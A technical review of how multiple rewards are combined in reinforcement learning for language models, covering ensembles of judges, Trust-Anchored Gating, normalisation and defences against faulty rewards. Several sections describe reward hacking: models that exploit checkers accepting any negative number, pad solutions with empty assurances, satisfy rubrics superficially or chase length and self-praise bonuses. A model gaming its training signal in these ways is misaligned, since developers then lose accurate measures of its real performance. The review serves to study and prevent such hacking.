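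In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model for each problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the mean of the judges' scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems, choosing by the minimum gave 13, and using the best single judge gave 9. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the mean and any other rule, although the best single judge overrated its chosen answers more. With so few correct answers to find, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

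### A crowd of evaluators that failed together

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the model being trained was its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers.

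When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The model had learned phrases that earned high rewards from most of the evaluators, even though these evaluators came from different developers.

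Their averaging rule was fairly conservative because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.31, so a single very low score reduces the reward a lot. A stricter rule might have delayed the collapse further, but it could not have detected phrases that inflated all four evaluators' scores.

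Including the correct answer in a small share of evaluation prompts worked better than adding three more evaluators. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and fell only slightly when 1% did. An evaluator that sees the answer can check the solution against it, so empty assurances are less likely to earn a reward. This remedy requires some problems with known answers, which may not exist for qualities such as helpfulness.

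### Ensembles when there are several rewards

Even a perfect ensemble would not have prevented the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, because their correctness and brevity rewards were exact checks. Five copies of an exact check always give the same result, so the mean, the minimum and the penalised score all equal the original 0 or 1, and training would have used the same rewards.

An ensemble can reduce the pressure towards guessing if the correctness reward comes from a fallible judge. In Li and colleagues' three-action model, with equal weights, a compatibility of 0.1 and a primary success rate of 0.9, the guess leads by 0.045 in expected training reward. If a judge wrongly rejects one in five of the long correct answers, the success rate used in training falls to 0.72 and the lead grows to 0.126. An ensemble that corrects the judge's mistakes brings the lead back to 0.045, so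 guessing still earns more. Under Dr.GRPO, the correction also raises the largest safe weight on brevity from 0.72 to 0.9 times the weight on correctness, which leaves more room for a defence that addresses how the rewards are combined.

A conservative ensemble could even make the combined reward worse. Suppose correctness has twice the weight of brevity, and four judges give a long correct answer to a hard problem scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. A short wrong guess gets 0 from all four judges and 1 for brevity. The correct answer gets the higher combined reward if the ensemble uses the judges' mean score, but the wrong guess does if it uses their lowest score.

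| Rule for the four judges | Long correct answer | Short wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 | 1 |
| Minimum | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 |

Taking the minimum of the judges' scores lowers the reward for correctness when the judges disagree, but doesn't change the reward for brevity, which is measured exactly. Judges probably disagree most about hard problems, where the model already has the most incentive to guess.

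Ensembles combine better with separate normalisation. Normalisation gives a noisy channel as much influence as a precise one, and averaging several models makes more of the noisy channel's influence reflect real differences. If real differences and one model's noise have equal variance, half of the variance in a single model's scores is noise. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts that share to a sixth. Averaging does not solve the problem of near ties, though.

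The design of the rewards can matter more than the number of evaluators. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts added a second question, about whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and summed the log-probabilities for the two questions. Solutions became almost half as long with no significant loss of accuracy. A bare guess would have failed both questions, so guessing was not an easy way to earn reward.

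The extra computation is another obstacle, because each learned channel needs its own ensemble, although exact checks for format or length do not. Fu and Xue measured about 0.38 seconds to score a batch of 32 responses with one reward model and 1.54 seconds with four. Training took about one hour with one model and four hours with four. Yuan and colleagues' conversation experiment had three learned channels, so using four models for each would require twelve. At Fu and Xue's speeds, and without running models in parallel, scoring a batch would take about 4.6 seconds with twelve models, compared with 1.1 seconds with three.

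Pretraining ensembles take far more compute to set up, although a developer could fine-tune the same few pretrained models for every channel. Other designs save compute by attaching several scoring layers to one shared network, or by merging the members, as WARM and UMM-RM do. The more the members share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes. Sharing a network across channels can also lead the reward models for different channels to make the same mistake. If the models for helpfulness and coherence both overrate lists, a summed reward counts that error twice.

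## Does it help to make secondary rewards depend on the main one?

Simply adding the rewards together gives a short wrong answer credit for being short, even when the scores are accurate. Gating avoids this by counting an auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the primary one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, gating prevented the collapse that occurred with most other methods, though rewarding brevity still reduced accuracy somewhat. Gating needs one reward that clearly matters most, and it works only as well as that reward does.

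### How gating works

Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With a primary reward $R_P$ and one auxiliary reward $R_A$, the training reward is

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds to a correct answer. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the maximum at 1. With several auxiliary rewards, each has its own $\lambda$. The table compares TAG at $\lambda = 1$ with the plain average of the two rewards.

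| Response | Correct | Brief | Plain average | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TAG and a weighted sum differ only in how they reward a short wrong answer. This matters most in groups without a correct answer, where GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of a small weight, so a weighted sum still reinforces the short wrong answer. Under TAG, every response in such a group scores 0, so the group has no effect on training.

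The paper's second theorem uses the same three-action model as the first. It shows that TAG drives the probability of a real attempt to 1 from any starting point and for any positive $\lambda$, provided that compatibility $\eta$ is below 1 and the primary success rate $\rho$ is above 0. This happens because a response that earns only the auxiliary reward scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is zero if the whole group scored 0 and negative otherwise.

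A guess and a real attempt have the same probability $\eta$ of earning both rewards. The rest of the time, the guess scores 0, while the attempt still has a chance $\rho$ of scoring $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the expected reward is 0.505 for an attempt and 0.10 for a guess. In one run under the plain average, guessing took over after about 10,000 updates. From the same starting point, TAG brought real attempts to 99% in 395 updates.

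### Why accuracy can still fall

The theorem treats a real attempt as a single action, but a language model can also learn to prefer some correct answers to others. At $\lambda = 1$, a short correct answer earns 1 and a long one earns 0.5. A model that solves 60% of problems, always with long answers, averages a reward of 0.30, while one that solves only 40%, always with short answers, averages 0.40. In this example, TAG gives the less accurate model the higher average reward whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

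GRPO can push the model away from long correct answers. Suppose a group contains three short correct answers, three long correct answers and two wrong ones. At $\lambda = 1$ the mean reward is 0.56, so the advantages are +1.12 for the short correct answers, −0.16 for the long correct ones and −1.44 for the wrong ones. Long correct answers get a negative advantage whenever the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are both correct and short exceeds 1. If half of the correct answers are short, this happens once more than two thirds of the group is correct. Standardising each channel separately doesn't change that threshold.

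*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two language models built by a single researcher, describes the same problem. The length reward began to penalize correct solutions for being long once more than two thirds of the solutions in a group were correct. Vollmer proves that the reward's sign flips and fixes this with a one-line clamp.

*CADENCE* (2026) rewards brevity through a fine-tuning loss on correct responses. The weight on a correct response of $G$ tokens is proportional to $1 - G/192$, where 192 is the maximum length, so a 48-token response gets three times the weight of a 144-token one. This term favours the shorter response without directly pushing the model away from the longer one.

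### Choosing the primary reward automatically

Developers usually know that correctness matters most, but TAG includes a procedure for identifying the primary reward automatically. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 updates, then picks the reward whose copy has changed least from the starting model. Li and colleagues reason that an easily exploited reward pulls a model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as giving the same negative answer to every problem. Joint training then restarts from the original model.

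They measure the movement by reverse KL divergence per token:

$$\text{KL}^{\text{rev}}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|y|\big]}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on channel $k$, and $|y|$ is the length of that copy's responses. Dividing by length makes the copies comparable, because a copy trained for brevity may write nine tokens while one trained for correctness writes hundreds.

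The direction of the KL divergence matters because each direction averages over different responses. Reverse KL averages over responses from the trained copy, so it includes any new behaviour and is larger the less likely that behaviour was under the starting model. Forward KL averages over responses from the starting model, which hardly ever contain the new behaviour. If 5% of the copy's responses are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, forward KL is at most $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, however strange the new responses are. In an example with bell curves, moving 5% of the probability six standard deviations away gives a forward KL of 0.05 and a reverse KL of 0.70.

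In mathematics, training the Qwen models on an auxiliary reward moved them 2.8 to 23 times as far as training them on correctness. In programming, it moved them 12 to 21 times as far. The procedure chose correctness, which moved the model least, every time. If it had measured distance by forward KL, it would have chosen brevity for the 4B model, because the distance was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

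The smallest of these margins may not be very reliable. For the 4B model, the reverse KL for correctness was 1.01 in the brevity comparison and 0.52 in the negative-answer comparison, although the correctness reward was the same. Repeating a measurement might therefore change it by a factor of two. With few channels, the extra training takes fairly little compute, since each copy trains on about 7.5% as much data as the main run.

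A more basic weakness is that the procedure picks the behaviour the model already produces most often, which may not be the most important one. In the three-action model, a copy that always takes one action has a reverse KL of $-\ln \pi_0(a)$, where $\pi_0(a)$ is that action's starting probability. If the model starts out guessing briefly half the time and making real attempts 5% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.69 for brevity and 3.00 for correctness, so the procedure picks brevity.

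A format reward that every response already earns is another difficult case. Training on it changes nothing, so the procedure would choose it over correctness as the main reward. Every response would then pass the gate, and TAG would reduce to a weighted sum of the other rewards, the rule it was meant to replace. A developer who knows which reward matters most should probably skip the selection procedure.

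### What TAG achieved

The table shows pass@4 for the two smaller Qwen models, with $\lambda = 1$ and correctness as the primary reward.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness only | Plain sum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
| Brief answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
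| Fast program | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Fast program | 4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Program that exits at once | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Program that exits at once | 4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

Training with the brevity reward made responses 33% shorter for the 1.7B model and 44% shorter for the 4B model than training on correctness alone. Pass@4 was 3 to 5 points lower. The accuracy of single responses fell from 31.0% to 28.2% for the 1.7B model and from 50.3% to 43.8% for the 4B model. The TAG reward favours the 4B model's shorter, less accurate responses, which averaged 0.39, compared with 0.31 for those of the more accurate model trained on correctness alone.

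Models trained with TAG also gave many short wrong answers, even though TAG doesn't reward them. Such answers made up 39% of the 1.7B model's responses, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points, so most of the short wrong answers replaced long wrong ones. The model probably learned to write briefly whether or not it could solve the problem. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%.

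With the speed reward, the programs' average running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the 1.7B model and from 486 to 434 for the 4B model. The share of programs that were correct and faster than a human-written solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5% for the 4B model but did not rise for the 1.7B model. The test set had only 185 problems, so the small gains in pass@4 may well be noise.

TAG also preserved more accuracy than the plain sum when models were trained on three rewards at once: correctness, brevity and negative answers. With TAG, the 1.7B model reached 25.5% accuracy and the 4B model 45.2%, while both were below 2% with the plain sum. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on correctness and brevity, its accuracy was 66.3% with TAG and 57.9% with the plain sum, compared with 70.8% when it was trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, TAG reached 71.1%.

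The Llama results are more mixed. With the negative-answer reward, TAG's pass@4 was 0.935 for the 3B model and 0.936 for the 8B model, about the same as with correctness alone. With the brevity reward, accuracy was 65.7% and 62.7%, against 76.6% for correctness alone. Several other rules also kept accuracy near 60% on at least one of these models, so gating seems to help most where accuracy collapses completely under other rules.

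TAG also made little difference compared with the plain sum when Llama-3.2-3B trained on the harder problems, which the model could rarely solve. Accuracy was 17.9% with TAG and 17.2% with the plain sum, a gap within the noise, and 20.1% with correctness alone.

### An earlier test of the same rule

Only Li and colleagues appear to have published tests of the complete TAG method, but Liu and colleagues had already tested an equivalent reward in *GDPO*. They replace an easy reward $r_k$ with a conditional one, which equals $r_k$ if a harder reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. In their mathematics experiment, a response earned the length reward only if it was correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. Adding this to the correctness reward gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a long correct one and 2 for a short correct one. These totals are twice the TAG reward at $\lambda = 1$.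 GRPO cancels the factor of two, so their GRPO run is an independent test of TAG's reward, though not of its procedure for choosing the primary channel.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B are below. The last column averages the accuracies on the paper's five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Length reward for | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
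| None | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | All responses | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO | Correct responses | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | All responses | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO | Correct responses | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Under GRPO, the condition raised accuracy on AIME by 3.1 points but did not improve the average. This is much weaker than TAG's results on the Qwen models, probably because the plain sum did little harm here. Many full solutions fit within the 4,000-token limit but not within Li and colleagues' 200-token limit.

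The condition helped more under GDPO, which was the only method in the table to finish above the untrained model on AIME. Separate normalisation can favour a guess just because short answers are rare, and gating fixes this. In the earlier group of six long correct solutions, one short guess and one long wrong attempt, gating lowers the guess's advantage from +0.91 to −1.73, the same as the long wrong attempt's.

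With a conditional length reward, developers could also use the weight to choose how strict the length limit should be. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of responses over the limit on both AIME and MATH. With the ordinary length reward, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed that share on AIME. Liu and colleagues also used a conditional length reward in programming, but did not compare it with an unconditional one.

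### Length limits that fit the problem

A brevity reward with a fixed length limit can be impossible to earn on hard problems. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examines eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems and finds that correct answers average about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. A 4,000-token limit would therefore reward a typical correct answer to an easy problem but not to a hard one. The paper instead sets each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of the lengths of that problem's correct answers. In a calculation on the stored responses, shorter correct answers then tended to have higher advantages, with a correlation of about −0.60 between length and advantage. The calculation involved no training, so it doesn't show that a model would learn from this signal.

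Arora and Zanette's 2025 method also adapts to each problem. As *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes it, a correct response $y$ to prompt $x$ earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(y) - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)$$

and a wrong one earns 0. The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A correct answer of average length earns $1 - \alpha/2$, whether the average is 300 tokens or 7,000. If $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

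### Strictly ranked objectives

Lexicographic reinforcement learning, an older approach that *EvoIdeator* (2026) traces to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998, compares policies on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. With accuracy ranked first, it would never give up any accuracy for brevity. TAG is less strict, because enough short correct answers can make up for solving fewer problems.

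Ranking individual responses correctly is not enough to prevent collapse. A weighted sum with 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but unlike TAG, it still rewards wrong answers for being short.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent strict priorities, so the rewards have to remain an ordered list. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) trains a separate specialist model for each objective. For each response from the model being trained, the method finds the highest-ranked objective on which the response falls short and uses that objective's specialist to correct it. It then removes any part of the correction that opposes a higher-ranked specialist. In mathematics tests with 30-billion-parameter models, choosing specialists in ranked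 order worked better than choosing them at random, and removing the opposing parts further strengthened the two highest-ranked skills.

A reward labelled lexicographic can still put secondary criteria ahead of primary ones. *EvoIdeator* grades scientific ideas on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward counts only those, so the maximum is 5. Otherwise, the reward counts all nine. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones therefore earns 7, more than one that meets every primary criterion. The paper counts all nine to give more feedback early in training, whereas gating would withhold the secondary credit until the idea met the primary criteria.

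### When gating does not work

Gating is unsuitable when two rewards matter equally, or when an auxiliary property matters even if the main task fails. Suppose helpfulness is the primary reward and harmlessness the auxiliary one. When a user makes a dangerous request, a helpful but harmful answer earns 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$, while a harmless refusal earns 0. Making harmlessness the primary reward fixes this case, but then refusing to answer a harmless question also earns 0.5. Li and colleagues leave the use of several primary rewards to future work.

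Gating also doesn't help a model learn a task that it never solves. If no response earns the primary reward, every response scores 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. In *The Halt Vector*'s collection, this was true of 17.4% of problems. Gating is no worse than training on correctness alone here, but a developer may need easier problems or partial credit to get training started.

The theorem covers only rewards of 0 or 1, so it does not apply to partial credit. If the primary reward is the share of tests passed, TAG gives 0.5 to a fast program that passes half of them but only 0.45 to a slow one that passes 90%. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their programming experiments by giving the length reward only to programs that pass every test.

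The greatest risk is a primary reward that the model can exploit. If a short, incorrect response passes the correctness check, it earns the full reward of 1, twice as much as a long, correct solution. The procedure for choosing the primary reward doesn't rule out an exploitable one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can barely change the model and still not match what the designers want. For example, a judge that favours confident answers may hardly change a model that already sounds confident. TAG could then choose that judge as the primary reward and give credit for a correct answer only when it sounds confident.

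## What if one of the rewards is itself wrong?

A rule for combining rewards cannot correct a faulty one. If a checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets the same rewards as a right answer with the same format and length, so normalisation, weighting and gating reinforce the two equally. A combination rule can at most limit how much the faulty reward matters. Beyond that, developers have to repair the reward itself or change the update so that training is less likely to exploit the fault. Researchers have tested most of these fixes on one reward at a time.

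### Answer checkers that accept wrong answers

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with deliberately flawed checkers. Their mathematics checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number, and their programming checker accepted any program that contained a certain common keyword. In mathematics, the models often kept their ordinary reasoning and only put a minus sign in front of the final answer. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the flaw even when only half of the training problems had the faulty checker.

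Li and colleagues used this flaw in their negative-answer experiments, but they put it in a separate auxiliary reward alongside an exact correctness check. In the original version, a wrong negative answer earns the correctness reward, which would open the gate. Their good results with gating therefore apply to a faulty auxiliary reward, not to a faulty primary one.

Where a checker errs may matter more than how often. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) builds on a finding by Egashira and colleagues that the pattern of errors, not the overall rate, determines whether training levels off or collapses. The proposed reason is that training reinforces a wrong response on prompts where the checker accepts it and penalises the same response on all others.

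Suppose the model can give the same stock answer to any problem, the checker accepts that answer on a share $q$ of problems, and the model's average reward is $p$. The stock answer then scores about $q - p$ above its group's average. If $p$ is 0.2, a stock answer that passes on 30% of problems scores 0.10 above average and becomes more common during training, while one that passes on 2% scores 0.18 below average and disappears. A checker with many scattered errors could therefore do less harm than one with fewer errors that all favour the same answer. Negative numbers are the worst case, because the flawed checker accepts them on every problem.

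Developers can look for such errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Typical faults are running only some of the tests or ignoring the arguments of a tool call. Once training has started, the checker's scores are a poor guide to reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) establishes limits on how well those scores alone can reveal or correct it. In its language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

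### Learned rewards that favour length

Li and colleagues call length exploitation the best-documented form of reward hacking in training with human feedback. An early defence was *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and optimises only the quality output.

Suppose a reward model's score equals quality plus 0.01 per word. A 300-word answer with a quality of 2 then scores 5, and a 100-word answer with a quality of 3 scores 4. Ranking the answers by the quality output alone reverses their order. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so a reward model cannot cleanly separate quality from length using preference data. This method also handles only biases the developer has already identified.

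A separate brevity reward could also remove the length bias. In this example, subtracting 0.01 per word would cancel the bias exactly, but the developer would have to know its size. Standardising the two rewards separately would then change their relative scale, so the penalty would no longer match the bias. Li and colleagues group *ODIN* with work on the gap between a single reward and the true one, not with work on combining rewards.

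### Rubrics that a model can satisfy superficially

A rubric can fail because the grader misapplies it or because it leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but only for evaluation.

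Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong credits before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
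| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A grader's error rate on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on what training adds to them. At the start of training, the weak grader wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten, but by the end most of the new credits were wrong. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine, so using a larger policy did not prevent the problem.

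The weak grader's errors fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, giving credit for something the response only implied, and accepting content on roughly the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

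Even accurate grading did not make the answers better overall. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the share satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Taking the minimum or the product of the criterion scores would not help here, because neither penalises a fault that no criterion mentions. This evidence is correlational, each setting had a single training run, and the panel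 members may share blind spots with the graders.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing a sum of rewards in which one is wrong. They scored each response with an ordinary rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The bonus was large, since they counted a task as completed once the ordinary score exceeded 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, using one of four kinds of bonus in each run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to pursue the bonus while the ordinary score fell or stopped improving.

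| Training reward | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the instruction-following runs, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful responses than in failed ones, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and hacking began at step 478. Training on the real task probably makes a harmless feature more common first, which then gives the model many chances to earn the bonus. In the two runs without hacking, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the model to discover before training ended.

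As with checkers, developers can repair a rubric before training, which is the aim of *RubricArmor* (2026). Yang and colleagues proposed removing criteria at random during training. Because the two methods apply at different stages, a developer could use both.

### Repairing a learned reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies bounded reward shaping, which limits how much a model can gain from extreme scores. One way to do this is to pass each score through the sigmoid function, which the log-sigmoid sum also uses. Raw scores of 0, 2 and 6 become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998, so going from 2 to 6 adds less than a third as much reward as going from 0 to 2.

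GRPO can undo the levelling off of a bounded reward. If seven responses have a raw score of 6 and one has 8, their bounded scores differ by only 0.002, but the response with 8 still gets an advantage of 2.65. With Dr.GRPO, its advantage would stay small. The best evidence that levelling off helps with two rewards comes from the log-sigmoid sum in the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, which used PPO rather than GRPO.

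Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward model directly. Many reward models turn a response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculate the score as $w^\top h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. The method collects pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one, then averages the difference in $h$ between the two. Doing this for several kinds of flaw gives several directions, and the edit removes the part of $w$ that lies along them:

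$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose $h$ has only two parts, quality and false authority, and $w$ is $(2, 1)$. A good response at $(2, 0)$ scores 4, and a flawed one at $(1, 3)$ scores 5. With $\alpha = 1$, $w$ becomes $(2, 0)$, so the good response still scores 4 and the flawed one scores 2. With $\alpha$ above 1, false authority lowers the score.

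The test set contained 967 pairs of good and flawed responses, which were nearly equal in length in the legal and policy pairs. On the kinds of flaw that the edit targeted, the eight reward models ranked an average of 62.3% of pairs correctly before the edit and 86.2% after it. The better of two fine-tuning baselines reached 69.6%. (The paper's text gives a gain of 21.1 points, but its main results show 24.) On other kinds of flaw, the average barely changed, although three of the eight models got slightly worse.

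These tests only compared scores for existing responses, one reward model at a time. Nobody trained a language model on an edited reward, so it is unclear whether the model would learn to exploit a new weakness once the edit had removed the old one. The edit can also change the spread of a reward's scores, which changes how much that reward influences a plain sum. Normalising each reward separately would remove that side effect.

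### Steering the update away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward alone and change the update. They argue that reward hacking often exploits a sharp peak, where a small change in a response, such as its formatting, makes the score jump. Their method therefore maximises

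$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average training reward, $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised term is large when small changes to the parameters alter the reward a lot, so training favours flatter regions. In one run, a small model learned school mathematics from a judge model that could see the right answer. The gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and penalising it prevented the collapse.

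Gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a learned reward model, a judge model or rules. The rule-based reward was the sum of a correctness reward and a format reward, so this is one of the few defences against faulty rewards that has been tested on a combined reward. In that test, gradient regularisation kept training from focusing too much on format.

The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a bell-shaped policy, and language models have neither. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A preference for length is probably such an error, because the score rises smoothly as the response grows. A model that has already collapsed to guessing may also be in a flat region, since small parameter changes would leave it guessing.

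### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where a learned reward is most likely to be accurate, but it does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a correct answer and a mistake that the reward accepts both earn the same reward $r$, the ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same. For example, suppose a model starts with 10% correct answers and 1% accepted mistakes, and both earn a reward of 1 while all other responses earn 0. A penalty of 0.2 leads to about 86% correct answers and 9% accepted mistakes. The penalty protects a model that starts with few accepted mistakes, but it cannot remove them, and making it strong enough to keep them rare also prevents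 correct answers from becoming common.

The amount of drift is also an unreliable warning sign. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues leaked the answers in the prompts of one training run, the KL divergence rose much as it did in a clean run. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve results.

According to Li and colleagues' summary, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that a KL penalty alone fails when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose that a reward overrates a response by $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the starting model. Training then raises the probability of such responses to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

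| Overestimate | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

If a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can increase that reward without limit while its KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero, so no fixed KL penalty discourages the change. Almost all responses stay the same, so the true reward hardly improves. If the errors were normally distributed, extreme overestimates would be so rare that making them common would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. A bounded reward cannot have heavy-tailed errors, so bounding the score and penalising drift work well together. Checks that give 0 or 1 are also bounded, although a model can still exploit their flaws.

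### Faulty rewards under each combination rule

In most tests, the faulty reward is an auxiliary one. The table draws mainly on Li and colleagues' experiments with the negative-answer reward, where the correctness reward was exact. Combinations marked "Inference" have no direct test.

| Rule | Faulty auxiliary reward | Faulty primary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Tested: accuracy collapsed | Tested with weak rubric graders: the reward rose but quality did not follow |
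| Separate normalisation | Tested: accuracy collapsed, but a faulty readability reward did less harm | Inference: accepted mistakes count for more when they are rare |
| More weight on the primary reward | Tested: protected one of two Qwen models | Inference: strengthens the fault |
| Adaptive weights | Inference: harmful if few responses earn the faulty reward | Inference: weight falls only after exploitation has raised the score |
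| Minimum level for a reward | Tested: accuracy collapsed | Inference: the model can reach the level through accepted mistakes |
| Minimum or product | Tested: one of four models kept most of its accuracy | Tested once: helped when the other reward detected cheating |
| Gating | Tested: accuracy matched training on correctness alone | Inference: accepted mistakes open the gate |

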